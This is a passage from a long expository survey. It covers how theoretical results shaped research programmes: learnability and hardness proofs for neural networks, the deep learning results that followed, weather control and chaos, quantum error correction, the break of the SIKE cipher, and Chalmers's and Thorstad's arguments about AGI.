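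The shooting problem probably contributed to the decline, because one of the programme's best-known members left over it and researchers spent several years on repairs. It cannot explain why the decline continued after the repairs succeeded. The complexity proofs explain even less, because they applied equally to the methods that replaced logic. Bayesian networks spread despite Cooper's theorem, and researchers trained neural networks despite similar proofs about learning.

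The work of writing knowledge by hand is a better explanation. Bobrow and Stefik had found that much of what experts know is not in textbooks, and that the way to discover it is to build a program and let an expert see what it gets wrong. The knowledge also goes out of date. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' computers, had about 6,200 rules in 1987, and its maintainers expected to change about half of them every year.

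Errors do more damage in logic-based programs than in most others. As Birnbaum pointed out, every statement follows from a contradiction, so one bad entry can make an entire knowledge base useless. Douglas Lenat's Cyc, which began in 1984 and was the largest attempt to write down common sense, dealt with this by dividing its knowledge into sections that each only had to be internally consistent. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), Lenat devoted 40 years to giving computers common sense. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* notes that critics have often harshly attacked Cyc for using huge resources to produce unimpressive results. Other researchers found they could get more from data than from writing axioms, though no theorem showed that Lenat's team could not finish.

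## Hardness proofs for machine learning and the success of neural networks, 1984–2019

Learning from data also ran into intractability. From 1984 onwards, theorists proved that many learning problems, including some involving neural networks, are infeasible in the worst case. Large neural networks succeeded even though these proofs were correct and practitioners had their own reasons to doubt that the networks would work.

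### Valiant's definition of learnability

Proving that something is too hard to learn requires a definition of learning. The standard one comes from *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). Suppose we know that the right rule belongs to a certain class, such as rules of the form "an elephant is anything with property A and property B and so on", but we don't know which rule it is. A learner receives random examples and has to produce a rule. The class is learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm will very probably produce a rule that is right about almost all new examples from the same source. The algorithm must do this for every rule in the class and every source of examples.

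The words "very probably" and "almost all" make the definition achievable. Valiant compared the task to drawing marbles from an urn to find out what types it contains. If there are ten types, then by his formula about 2,900 draws are enough to be 99 per cent sure that the types not yet drawn make up less than 1 per cent of the marbles. This holds for any mixture, because a type that hasn't appeared after so many draws is almost certainly rare.

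The elephant rule is easy to learn. The learner starts by assuming that an elephant must have every property on its list and crosses off each property that some elephant turns out to lack. Valiant imagined a robot teaching this rule to other robots just by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appeared.

Leslie Valiant found fast algorithms for learning three classes of logical rules, but he suspected that the learnable classes were severely limited. If so, a teacher would have to work much like a programmer, breaking harder concepts into simple ones and teaching them in order. He expected the most difficult skills to require some explicit programming.

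A proof that a class is learnable is very strong because the algorithm has to work for every source of examples. For the same reason, one contrived source is enough to prove that a class is not learnable, which makes such a proof correspondingly weak.

### Training three units

Backpropagation had revived interest in neural networks by 1988, but it ran very slowly. That year Blum and Rivest asked in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* whether a better training algorithm might exist. They considered a network of three threshold units, two hidden and one output, with any number of inputs. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make this network give the right answer for every training example.

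Their proof is a reduction from a problem called set splitting. Suppose we want to divide some people into two teams so that no group on a list ends up entirely on one team. With three people, Ann, Bob and Cat, and the groups {Ann, Bob} and {Bob, Cat}, we can put Bob on one team and Ann and Cat on the other. In general the problem is NP-complete.

To turn it into a training problem, we give the network one input per person, which is 1 if that person is present. The training examples are:

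- Nobody is present, and the output must be 1.
- One person is present alone, and the output must be 0. There is one such example for each person.
- Exactly one of the listed groups is present, and the output must be 1. There is one such example for each group.

Suppose the output unit computes "and", so the network outputs 1 only if both hidden units fire. When Ann is alone, the output must be 0, so at least one hidden unit does not fire. We put her on team 1 if the first unit does not fire and on team 2 otherwise, and do the same for everyone else.

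This never puts a whole group on one team. When nobody is present, the weighted sum is 0 and both units fire, so their thresholds are zero or negative. If the first unit is silent for Ann alone and for Bob alone, both weights are below its threshold and therefore negative. Their sum is lower still, so the unit is also silent when Ann and Bob are present together. But Ann and Bob are a listed group, so the output should have been 1.

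Weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid division into teams. We can also turn any valid division into weights that fit the examples. For n people, we give the first unit a weight of −1 for each member of team 1, n for everyone else and a threshold of −½, and we set up the second unit in the same way for team 2. Blum and Rivest used three extra inputs and six more examples to rule out the other functions the output unit might compute. A fast algorithm for training this network would therefore solve set splitting quickly, and P would equal NP.

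The theorem applies to a fixed, very small network that must fit every example, however awkward the examples are. Engineers can choose a different network, and Blum and Rivest themselves showed how this can help. If the output unit computes XOR instead, training can still be NP-complete, but a single perceptron that also receives the product of every pair of inputs can fit the same examples and takes only polynomial time to train.

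A large enough network removes the difficulty. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct examples with d inputs each. We use d weights to give each example a different position on a line. We then add n hidden units, each of which outputs zero up to some point on the line and rises steadily after it. The first unit starts to rise just before the first example, the second between the first and second examples, and so on. We choose the first unit's output weight to get the first example right. The second unit has no effect on that example, so we can choose its output weight to get the second example right, and continue to the last example without changing any earlier weight.

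Nobody trains networks this way, and a network built like this might be useless on new examples. But the construction shows that fitting the data is hard only when the network has little spare capacity.

### Learning as code-breaking

Blum and Rivest left open whether a learner could succeed with another kind of model. In 1994, Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that it could not for several classes of rules, including networks of threshold units with a fixed number of layers.

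They started from public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. In a toy version of the RSA system, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3. To encrypt a number, we raise it to the power 3 and take the remainder after dividing by 33, so 4 becomes 31 and 5 becomes 26. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many numbers as she likes, so she can make her own training examples, each an encrypted number labelled with whether the original was even or odd.

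Suppose a learning algorithm could use these examples to label new encrypted numbers. Earlier work had shown that anyone who can guess only slightly more often than chance whether the original number is odd can recover the whole message, so the algorithm would have broken RSA. Experts believe this is infeasible on an ordinary computer with real keys, which are hundreds of digits long.

Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that raising the encrypted number to the power 7 and taking the remainder after division by 33 recovers the original number. Kearns and Valiant showed that a threshold network with a few layers can do this calculation if each example also includes certain powers of the encrypted number. So a small network with the right weights exists, but no fast algorithm can find it, or anything else that recovers the original number, from examples alone.

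This result still holds. If RSA is secure, no network of feasible size will learn to decrypt RSA messages from messages paired with their encrypted versions. An AI system might break RSA by discovering a fast way to factor large numbers, but then the theorem's assumption that RSA is secure would be false.

Photographs and sentences are different because nobody designed them to hide their patterns. The theorem shows that some rules a small network can express are infeasible to learn, but not that recognising a cat is one of them. The Ingenia theorem later revived this kind of argument against human-level AI.

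### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems are about whether data gives a learner any information about cases it has not seen. Suppose there are three yes-or-no inputs, which gives eight possible cases and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of six cases, all of which match the first input, and has to guess the other two.

Four of the 256 labellings agree with what the learner has seen, one for each way of labelling the last two cases. If all 256 were equally likely to begin with, these four are equally likely now. Any guess about those two cases is therefore completely right for one of the four labellings, half right for two and completely wrong for one, so a learner that continues the pattern averages 50 per cent, the same as one that contradicts it.

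Wolpert (1996) proved general results of this kind in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. They apply even to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data, testing several algorithms on it and choosing the one that performs best. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the one that performs worst works equally well. Wolpert and Macready (1997) extended the argument to algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

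The toy example depends on all 256 labellings being equally likely, which is far from true of real data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured the difference by compression. The chance that any program can shorten a string of random labels by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million. But they used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets substantially, even after counting the size of the network.

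Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he never claimed all problems were equally likely. He used that assumption as a mathematical tool. He also points out that showing some problems are more likely than others doesn't tell us which algorithm to use, since an algorithm does well only if its assumptions match the problems it is used on.

Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that neural networks are suited to real problems. They rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned, although the data had no spatial structure. Language models assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, even before any training. A bias towards simple patterns seems to suit a wide range of real problems, though only experience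 can establish that.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) explain why theorists could accept the no-free-lunch theorems and still recommend some algorithms over others. Many standard algorithms need the user to supply a model, which contains assumptions about the problem. Theorists can show that such an algorithm makes good use of the model without showing that the model is true. The theorems still rule out learning without any assumptions, but no engineer needs to do that.

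### The practical worries of the 1990s

Researchers who had never read these proofs had other reasons to avoid large networks. One was the risk that training would stop at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

Another problem was the vanishing gradient. Backpropagation multiplies the effects of successive layers, and the S-shaped curve used in the 1980s has a slope of at most ¼. If the connecting weights are about 1, a signal passing back through ten layers shrinks by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the early layers hardly learn.

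The third worry was overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training data that don't hold for new examples. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements but may swing wildly between them. Statisticians therefore advised using a model just flexible enough to capture the real pattern. A standard textbook warned that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". By this reasoning, networks with more weights than examples seemed certain to fail.

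These worries probably influenced researchers more than the theorems did. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) that many people wrongly concluded that training a deep network from random weights was too difficult. Most computer vision researchers believed that people had to design vision systems by hand. Around 2012 their leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

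### The ImageNet result

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual competition to recognise objects in photographs. The training set contained about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a hand-labelled collection. Each program could make five guesses for each new image. The Toronto network missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

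The network had eight layers and 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced the vanishing gradient problem by replacing units that used an S-shaped curve with units that output zero for negative totals and the total itself for positive ones. The slope is 1 for positive totals, so the signal does not shrink when it passes through those units. In one test, a network with these units reached the same error six times faster than one with S-shaped units.

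Overfitting was a problem for Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. They made the training set 2,048 times larger by shifting and mirroring the images, though the copies were very similar, and they randomly switched off units during training. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors. They expected faster processors and more data alone to improve the results, and they later thought that neural networks had disappointed people in the 1980s because both were lacking.

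The researchers needed only weights that did well on photographs. They had not found the best possible weights or shown that the same method would work on arbitrary data, so their results did not contradict any theorem.

### Random labels

The usual explanation for such successes was that something about the networks, or the precautions taken in training them, kept them from memorising the data. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, by replacing the labels with random ones. A picture of a frog might now be labelled "truck", and there was no longer any real pattern linking images to labels for a network to learn.

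| Labels | Precautions against overfitting | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | two | 100% | 89.05% |
| Real | neither of the two | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | neither of the two | 100% | 9.78% |

These figures are for a network with about 1.6 million weights. It memorised the random labels perfectly, and training took only a little longer than usual. On new images it did no better than chance, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems. A larger network memorised over 95 per cent of random labels on ImageNet.

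The experiment was a problem for the existing theory of learning. Many of the theory's guarantees depend only on which functions a network can represent. They limit how far accuracy can fall between the training images and new ones, whatever the labels are. Because accuracy fell by 90 percentage points with random labels, no such guarantee could explain why it fell by only about 14 points with real ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that the usual precautions against overfitting helped but were not essential.

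Their result showed that a network's ability to memorise is a poor guide to how well it will do on real data, but not that overfitting never happens. As late as 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* attempted to reconcile the finding with the idea that learners succeed by preferring simple explanations.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied what happens when a model keeps growing after it can fit its data perfectly. In one experiment they trained a simple type of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of adjustable weights per output. The error on new images first fell and then rose, as the textbooks predicted. It peaked at 10,000 weights, one for each image, where the model was useless. With more weights, the error fell again, to below its earlier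 minimum. They called this pattern double descent.

With exactly as many weights as examples, there is generally only one way to fit the data, and it may be very contorted. With more weights, there are many ways to fit them, and the procedure in this experiment produced the one with the smallest weights, which tends to be the smoothest. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting curves to ten points. When they increased the number of units from 40 to 4,000, a measure of the size of the weights fell from about 695 to about 159, and the curve became visibly smoother.

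The traditional warning about overfitting is sound if the learner may end up with any rule that fits the data, but it overlooked that training favours some rules over others. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for simple linear models, the usual training method finds a solution with small weights. Belkin and colleagues conjectured a similar preference for deep networks. They also thought that bad starting points do more harm to small networks, which would explain why local minima seemed such a serious problem when all networks were small.

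Double descent probably does not explain the 2012 ImageNet result. By Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb, fitting a million images in 1,000 categories perfectly might take a billion weights, and Krizhevsky's network had 60 million. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that some later researchers have doubted that the pattern is inherent to deep learning. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists forerunners from 1989 onwards, so evidence against the textbook view had been in print for over twenty years when large networks began to win competitions.

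### What the theorists had claimed

The theorists had not ruled any of this out. Blum and Rivest wrote that a different network or input encoding might make a hard training problem easy. Valiant stressed that a learner has to be right only about natural inputs. Wolpert made a similar point in his reply about uniform distributions.

The theorists' expectations about practice were less reliable than their theorems. Networks with millions of weights now routinely fit all their training data, although Blum and Rivest thought NP-completeness usually meant that people could solve only small instances exactly. Valiant's expectation that hard skills would need explicit programming also looks too pessimistic, since networks have learned to translate between languages without anyone writing translation rules. In both cases, the theorists had good reason to treat the worst case as a fair guide to practice,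 because nobody yet had the data or computers to test whether it was.

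## Weather control, quantum computing and isogeny cryptography, 1945–2026

Unexpected theoretical results have also changed what people outside AI could hope to build. Meteorologists gave up precise control of the weather, partly because of a discovery about how fast forecast errors grow. Physicists who had doubted that a quantum computer could run for long learned that it could, even with faulty parts. Within a weekend, cryptographers lost a leading candidate for a new encryption standard.

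### The plan to control the weather

In October 1945 Vladimir Zworykin, an RCA engineer who had helped develop television, proposed using electronic computers to forecast the weather and eventually control it. Fleming, in *The Climate Engineers*, quotes Zworykin's hope that an international organisation would "channel the world's weather" to limit the damage from disasters. Zworykin thought that, with a perfect forecast, a rapid-response force might stop a storm from forming by pouring oil on the sea or setting fires.

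John von Neumann, who had stopped working on logic and was now designing computers, told Zworykin that he agreed completely. At the end of 1945 he called a meeting of leading scientists in Princeton. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, they concluded that people might be able to change the weather deliberately.

Von Neumann thought a push in the right place might redirect a storm with "perfectly practical amounts of energy", because unstable weather amplifies small changes. His ambition is often summed up in the line "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces those words to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was recalling a talk von Neumann gave around 1950.

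Chemists soon seemed to have found a way to change the weather. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer of General Electric put dry ice in a freezer and saw his breath turn into ice crystals. That November he dropped six pounds of dry ice from an aeroplane into a cloud and left a three-mile streak of snow. His boss, the Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir, began telling reporters that people would be able to redirect hurricanes.

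### Lorenz and the growth of errors

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, found the difficulty in the late 1950s while running a model of the atmosphere with only 12 variables. In the usual story, he restarted a run from a printout that had rounded the numbers to three decimal places. The new run followed the old one for a while and then produced completely different weather. Lewis and Lakshmivarahan report in *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* that leading forecasters were sceptical when Lorenz presented his results in Tokyo in 1960.

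Lorenz showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) that, in a system of three equations with no random element, two starting states that differ very slightly can lead to very different outcomes. An expert quoted by the American Institute of Physics had already warned in 1957 of an "effective time barrier" to detailed forecasts, because disturbances too small to observe could grow into large weather systems within days.

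Errors in forecasting a large weather system double about every three days, according to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024). Suppose we know a storm's position to within 1 kilometre, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1,000 kilometres. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 30 days. If we measure a thousand times better, to within a metre, we gain only another 30 days. To forecast a year ahead, which allows about 122 doublings, we would have to know the storm's position to within a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

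The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict. In 1969 Lorenz argued that errors grow faster at smaller scales, since errors in a cloud double sooner than errors in the storm around it, and errors in the eddies inside the cloud double sooner still. Palmer illustrates this with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes removes some error, but the remaining error is at a smaller scale and grows twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3½ days. The next halving gains 1¾ days, and each later one gains half as much as the one before, so the forecast never extends beyond 14 days.

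When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid flow have such a horizon. The familiar two-week figure comes from separate work in 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days and extrapolated from that. The limit on forecasting therefore rests on simulations and a plausible argument, and is weaker than a theorem like Gödel's.

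### Why people stopped trying to steer storms

Chaos does not strictly rule out control. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) describes how two Japanese scientists used tiny nudges to keep a toy model of the weather in whichever of two patterns they chose. But the real atmosphere is far more complicated, and unmeasured disturbances grow alongside the deliberate one. The effect of a nudge therefore soon becomes impossible to predict, whereas Zworykin's plan needed a perfect forecast before any intervention.

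Without a good forecast, it is also hard to tell whether an intervention worked. At a meeting in 1951, Langmuir said that cloud seeding had apparently turned a hurricane towards Georgia. Charles Hosler, a meteorologist, pointed out that forecasters had already predicted the turn from the surrounding winds. According to Fleming (2006), in *The pathological history of weather and climate modification*, Langmuir replied that Hosler was too stupid to deserve an explanation.

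Lorenz's work did not end the programme by itself. Between 1967 and 1972, well after his paper, the US Air Force spent about $3.6 million a year on secret cloud seeding over Vietnam and its neighbours, flying more than 2,600 missions to try to turn enemy supply routes to mud. Officials later claimed that the seeding had increased rainfall by at most 10 per cent, and admitted that they could not verify even that. The scandal led to an international treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which came into force in 1978. Fleming reports that federal money for weather modification then disappeared.

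Von Neumann himself came to fear what weather control might lead to. *Climate Engineering is Untested and Dangerous* (Fleming, 2009) quotes his warning about "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined".

Governments stopped trying to steer storms. The timing suggests that poor results and the Vietnam scandal did at least as much as chaos theory to end that work, although chaos helps to explain the poor results. Some local agencies still pay for cloud seeding, which Fleming says can apparently increase rain and snow on the windward side of mountains by up to 10 per cent.

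Forecasting continued, but its goal changed to estimating probabilities. Meteorologists now run an "ensemble" of forecasts, typically about 50, from slightly different starting conditions. If 15 of the 50 produce a storm, meteorologists can put its probability at about 30 per cent. Van Nostrand and Altair, who studied the practical uses of chaos theory, found that researchers had accepted the case for ensembles some two decades before computers were cheap enough to run them. The main national agencies adopted the method in the early 1990s. Palmer notes that relief agencies now send supplies before a disaster if its probability passes a level they set in advance.

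### Machine learning and the two-week limit

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of weather records now forecast at least as well as the best physics-based models. This was a surprise. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, cite an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate applied only to forecasting by finding a past day that closely matched today and copying what happened next. A neural network doesn't need a close match, because it learns how weather changes in general and can apply what happened in one region to another.

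Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the two-week limit using a network called GraphCast. They ran forecasts from two starting times on each day of 2020 and compared them with the weather that followed. They then used backpropagation to adjust the starting conditions, but not the network's weights, so that each forecast fitted better. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. For 61 of the dates, they repeated the work with more precise arithmetic and over a longer period. These forecasts met the usual standard of usefulness for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33 days.

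Nobody can use this method for a real forecast, because it needs data on the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim present their result as proof that such starting conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time. Some of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another network, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, and the benefit peaked at four days.

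Hassanzadeh and colleagues provide another reason for caution. In physics-based models, very small errors grow much faster than large ones, as Lorenz argued. In the usual AI models they don't, because the training data consist of coarse snapshots, often 6 to 24 hours apart, that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version continuously and found that small errors grew rapidly in the one-hour version. Its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

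Vonich and Hakim's forecasts matched the real weather for weeks, so the two-week limit may be too pessimistic for large-scale patterns. But their model lacks the mechanism behind the limit, and they already knew the outcome, so their experiment cannot show how far ahead a forecaster could predict with better instruments.

### How theory rescued quantum computing

Pessimists about quantum computing had the stronger case at first. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and operates on many of them together so that wrong answers tend to cancel out. Richard Feynman suggested computing with quantum systems in 1982. In 1994 Peter Shor of Bell Laboratories found a fast quantum method for factoring large numbers, which would break RSA encryption.

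A little stray heat or magnetism can change a qubit and cause an error. If each operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, a calculation with 1,000 operations has a 37 per cent chance of finishing without an error. With 10,000 operations the chance is about 1 in 20,000, and factoring the numbers used in real encryption takes many millions of operations. In 1996 the physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called a large quantum computer an experimenter's nightmare.

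Engineers protect ordinary data by copying it. If we store a bit three times and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Physicists could not simply do the same with qubits, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and measuring a qubit to check it destroys the combination of 0 and 1 it was in.

Shor found a way round this in 1995. His code spreads the information in one qubit over nine and measures only whether certain qubits match. If the first of three qubits differs from the second, but the second matches the third, the first has probably flipped, and we can flip it back without learning whether the qubits held 0, 1 or a combination. A qubit can also have a second kind of error, which changes how its 0 and 1 parts relate to each other, so Shor used three groups of three to catch both kinds. The measurement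 also turns a slight error into either a complete flip or no error at all, so the correction can be exact.

This left one serious objection. The equipment that makes the corrections is also faulty, so it might add errors faster than it removes them. Several researchers answered this objection in 1996 by proving the threshold theorem. If every component's error rate is below a certain threshold, a quantum computer can run for as long as we like with as few errors as we like.

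In a simple version of the argument, suppose that a protected qubit fails only when two of its components fail together, and that this could happen in 100 ways. An error rate of p then becomes about 100p². If p is 0.1 per cent, protection reduces it to 0.01 per cent. Protecting the protected qubits in the same way reduces the rate to one in a million, and a third round reduces it to one in ten billion. But if p starts at 2 per cent, the first round raises it to 4 per cent and the second to 16 per cent. The threshold in this example is 1 per cent. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, describes encoding above the threshold as "self defeating".

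At first the threshold seemed too low for hardware to meet. According to *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010), some early codes tolerated an error rate of only about 0.001 per cent if each qubit could interact only with its neighbours, as in many practical designs. A later method called the surface code, which arranges qubits in a grid, raised this to about 0.75 per cent. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put it between 0.5 and 1.1 per cent, depending on the assumptions. Better theory alone had raised the error rate engineers could tolerate by a factor of several hundred.

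In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google Quantum AI and collaborators reported memories that operated below the threshold. A code's distance is roughly the number of errors that must combine to corrupt the stored information. Each time they increased the distance by two, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.14. Their largest memory used 101 qubits at distance 7 and had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per correction cycle. If the trend continued, ten more such increases would bring the rate below one in a million, and each protected qubit would require about 1,450 physical qubits.

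The trend might not continue. The simplest versions of the threshold theorem assume that components fail independently, but when the Google team ran a simpler code for long periods, errors that struck many qubits at once appeared about once an hour. A memory is also much easier to build than a computer that does long calculations. Still, the original objection has failed, because errors that would otherwise accumulate can be corrected.

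### The break of SIKE

In response to the threat to RSA, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals in 2016 for encryption that a quantum computer could not break. One entry, SIKE, was based on SIDH, a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. SIKE survived almost five years of public review and advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted a paper and a program that broke it.

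SIKE uses elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + x with a rule for adding two solutions to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that respects this rule. Bob starts at a public curve, follows a secret route of isogenies and publishes the curve he reaches. In the smallest proposed version of SIKE, he takes 137 steps with about three choices at each, so there are about 10⁶⁵ possible routes. The best general attack searched from both the starting and final curves until the routes met, which would have taken more than 10³² operations.

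Alice chooses a secret route of her own. To agree on a key, each has to continue their own route from the other's destination, which takes some extra information. Bob therefore also announces where his route sends two particular points on the starting curve. Cryptographers knew that these extra points might be a weakness and had used them to attack variants of SIDH, but not SIKE itself.

In *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru exploited the points using a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. Two elliptic curves can be combined into a surface, and an isogeny from that surface almost always leads to another surface that cannot be separated into two curves. Kani worked out exactly when the new surface can be separated.

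The attacker guesses the first part of Bob's route, uses the announced points to construct an isogeny from a suitable surface, and checks whether the result separates. It always does if the guess is right, and the chance that it does after a wrong guess is less than 1 in 10¹²⁹. The attacker then moves on to the next part. A few hundred tests are enough because each part can be confirmed separately, as with a combination lock that clicks whenever a single digit is correct.

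*Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives approximate running times for the original program. Castryck and Decru later reported faster times, mainly because other researchers had improved the software. All these times are for a single processor core.

| Version of SIKE | NIST security level | Original program | Improved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | under 1 hour | 10 minutes |
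| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 hours | 55 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 hours | 3 hours 15 minutes |

Longer keys could not make SIKE secure. In *Breaking SIDH*, Damien Robert extended the attack to any starting curve and showed that the work of breaking a key grows no faster with key length than the work of using it. The only repair Castryck and Decru mention is impractical.

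The attack did not break other isogeny schemes such as CSIDH and SQISign, because they never reveal the extra points it needs. Nobody had found a fast way to solve the underlying problem of finding a route between two given curves. Research on SIDH in its original form stopped, but work on isogeny cryptography continued in a different direction.

Cryptographers soon used Kani's theorem to design schemes as well. Luciano Maino and others, who had independently found a similar attack, had already suggested in *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that such fast methods might have constructive uses. In 2023 Maino helped design an encryption scheme called FESTA, in which the sender disguises the extra points so that only the intended recipient can remove the disguise. The recipient then runs the attack to read the message. SQIsignHD, a 2023 variant of SQISign, uses Kani's theorem to produce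 shorter signatures more quickly.

### Why the outcomes differed

SIKE was fragile because an encryption scheme must resist every feasible attack, including those nobody has thought of, so a single successful attack could break it. Eleven years of failed attacks showed only that those attacks did not work. Quantum computing has a less strict goal, because components may fail as long as they fail rarely enough, and physicists who dislike one error-correcting code can try another. The goal of weather control was never defined so exactly, but steering a particular storm required a forecast that nobody could make, and there was no substitute for it.

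Users lost little when SIKE was broken, because NIST had chosen Kyber, a different kind of encryption, on the same day it advanced SIKE. Forecasters could also settle for probabilities, which people find useful. But Zworykin's rapid-response force could not have done much with a 30 per cent chance of a storm in an unknown place.

AGI is closer to quantum computing than to SIKE in these respects, because a machine could match people and still make mistakes, as they do, and researchers could replace neural networks if they had to. These three cases are too few and too famous to show how often programmes fail, but they suggest that unexpected results are especially likely to overturn claims that nobody can do something, such as a promise that no user will ever get an AI system to misbehave. A new proof would not take away an ability that a machine already has, such as translating a letter.

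## How forecasters and historians judge the plausibility of AI, 2010–2026

Anyone who forecasts AGI has to judge whether machines can gain abilities they don't yet have. Some forecasters base their judgment on what brains are, and others on trends in computing. Historians look at what became of technologies that people once called inevitable or impossible.

### Chalmers's argument from the brain

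Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that machines as intelligent as people will exist "before long, absent defeaters", and that far more intelligent ones will soon follow. By "before long" he meant within centuries. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

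He uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters such as nuclear war, a lack of interest in building AI, and deliberate prevention. He does not count everything that might prevent AI as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be close to "AI will come unless something stops it".

An unexpected theorem would show that people lack the ability to create AI, so it would have to refute one of Chalmers's premises rather than be a defeater. The first premise of his main argument is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws. The second is that people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to approximate its behaviour. The third is that an emulated brain would be an AI.

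The first premise is a claim about nature, so mathematics alone cannot refute it. Penrose thought the brain uses physical processes no computer can simulate. Chalmers replied that people could then build an artificial system using the same processes, since an AI need not be a computer.

The second premise is more vulnerable to a theoretical result. Someone might prove that simulating a brain takes more computation than anyone could supply, or that it depends on details too fine to measure. Showing that the brain is chaotic would not be enough on its own, because an emulation only has to behave as a brain might, just as a weather model can produce realistic storms without predicting the real ones.

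Chalmers also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have some foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. He admitted that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to copy.

Neither argument mentions neural networks, so a proof that neural networks cannot reach AGI would refute neither. Chalmers therefore gives reasons to think AGI is possible, but no assurance that the present method can achieve it.

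### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but challenges the claim that they would then improve themselves until they were far beyond us. Chalmers had assumed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

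Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person, helped create the computer, while the average person created nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation, from a time before the easy discoveries had been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer.

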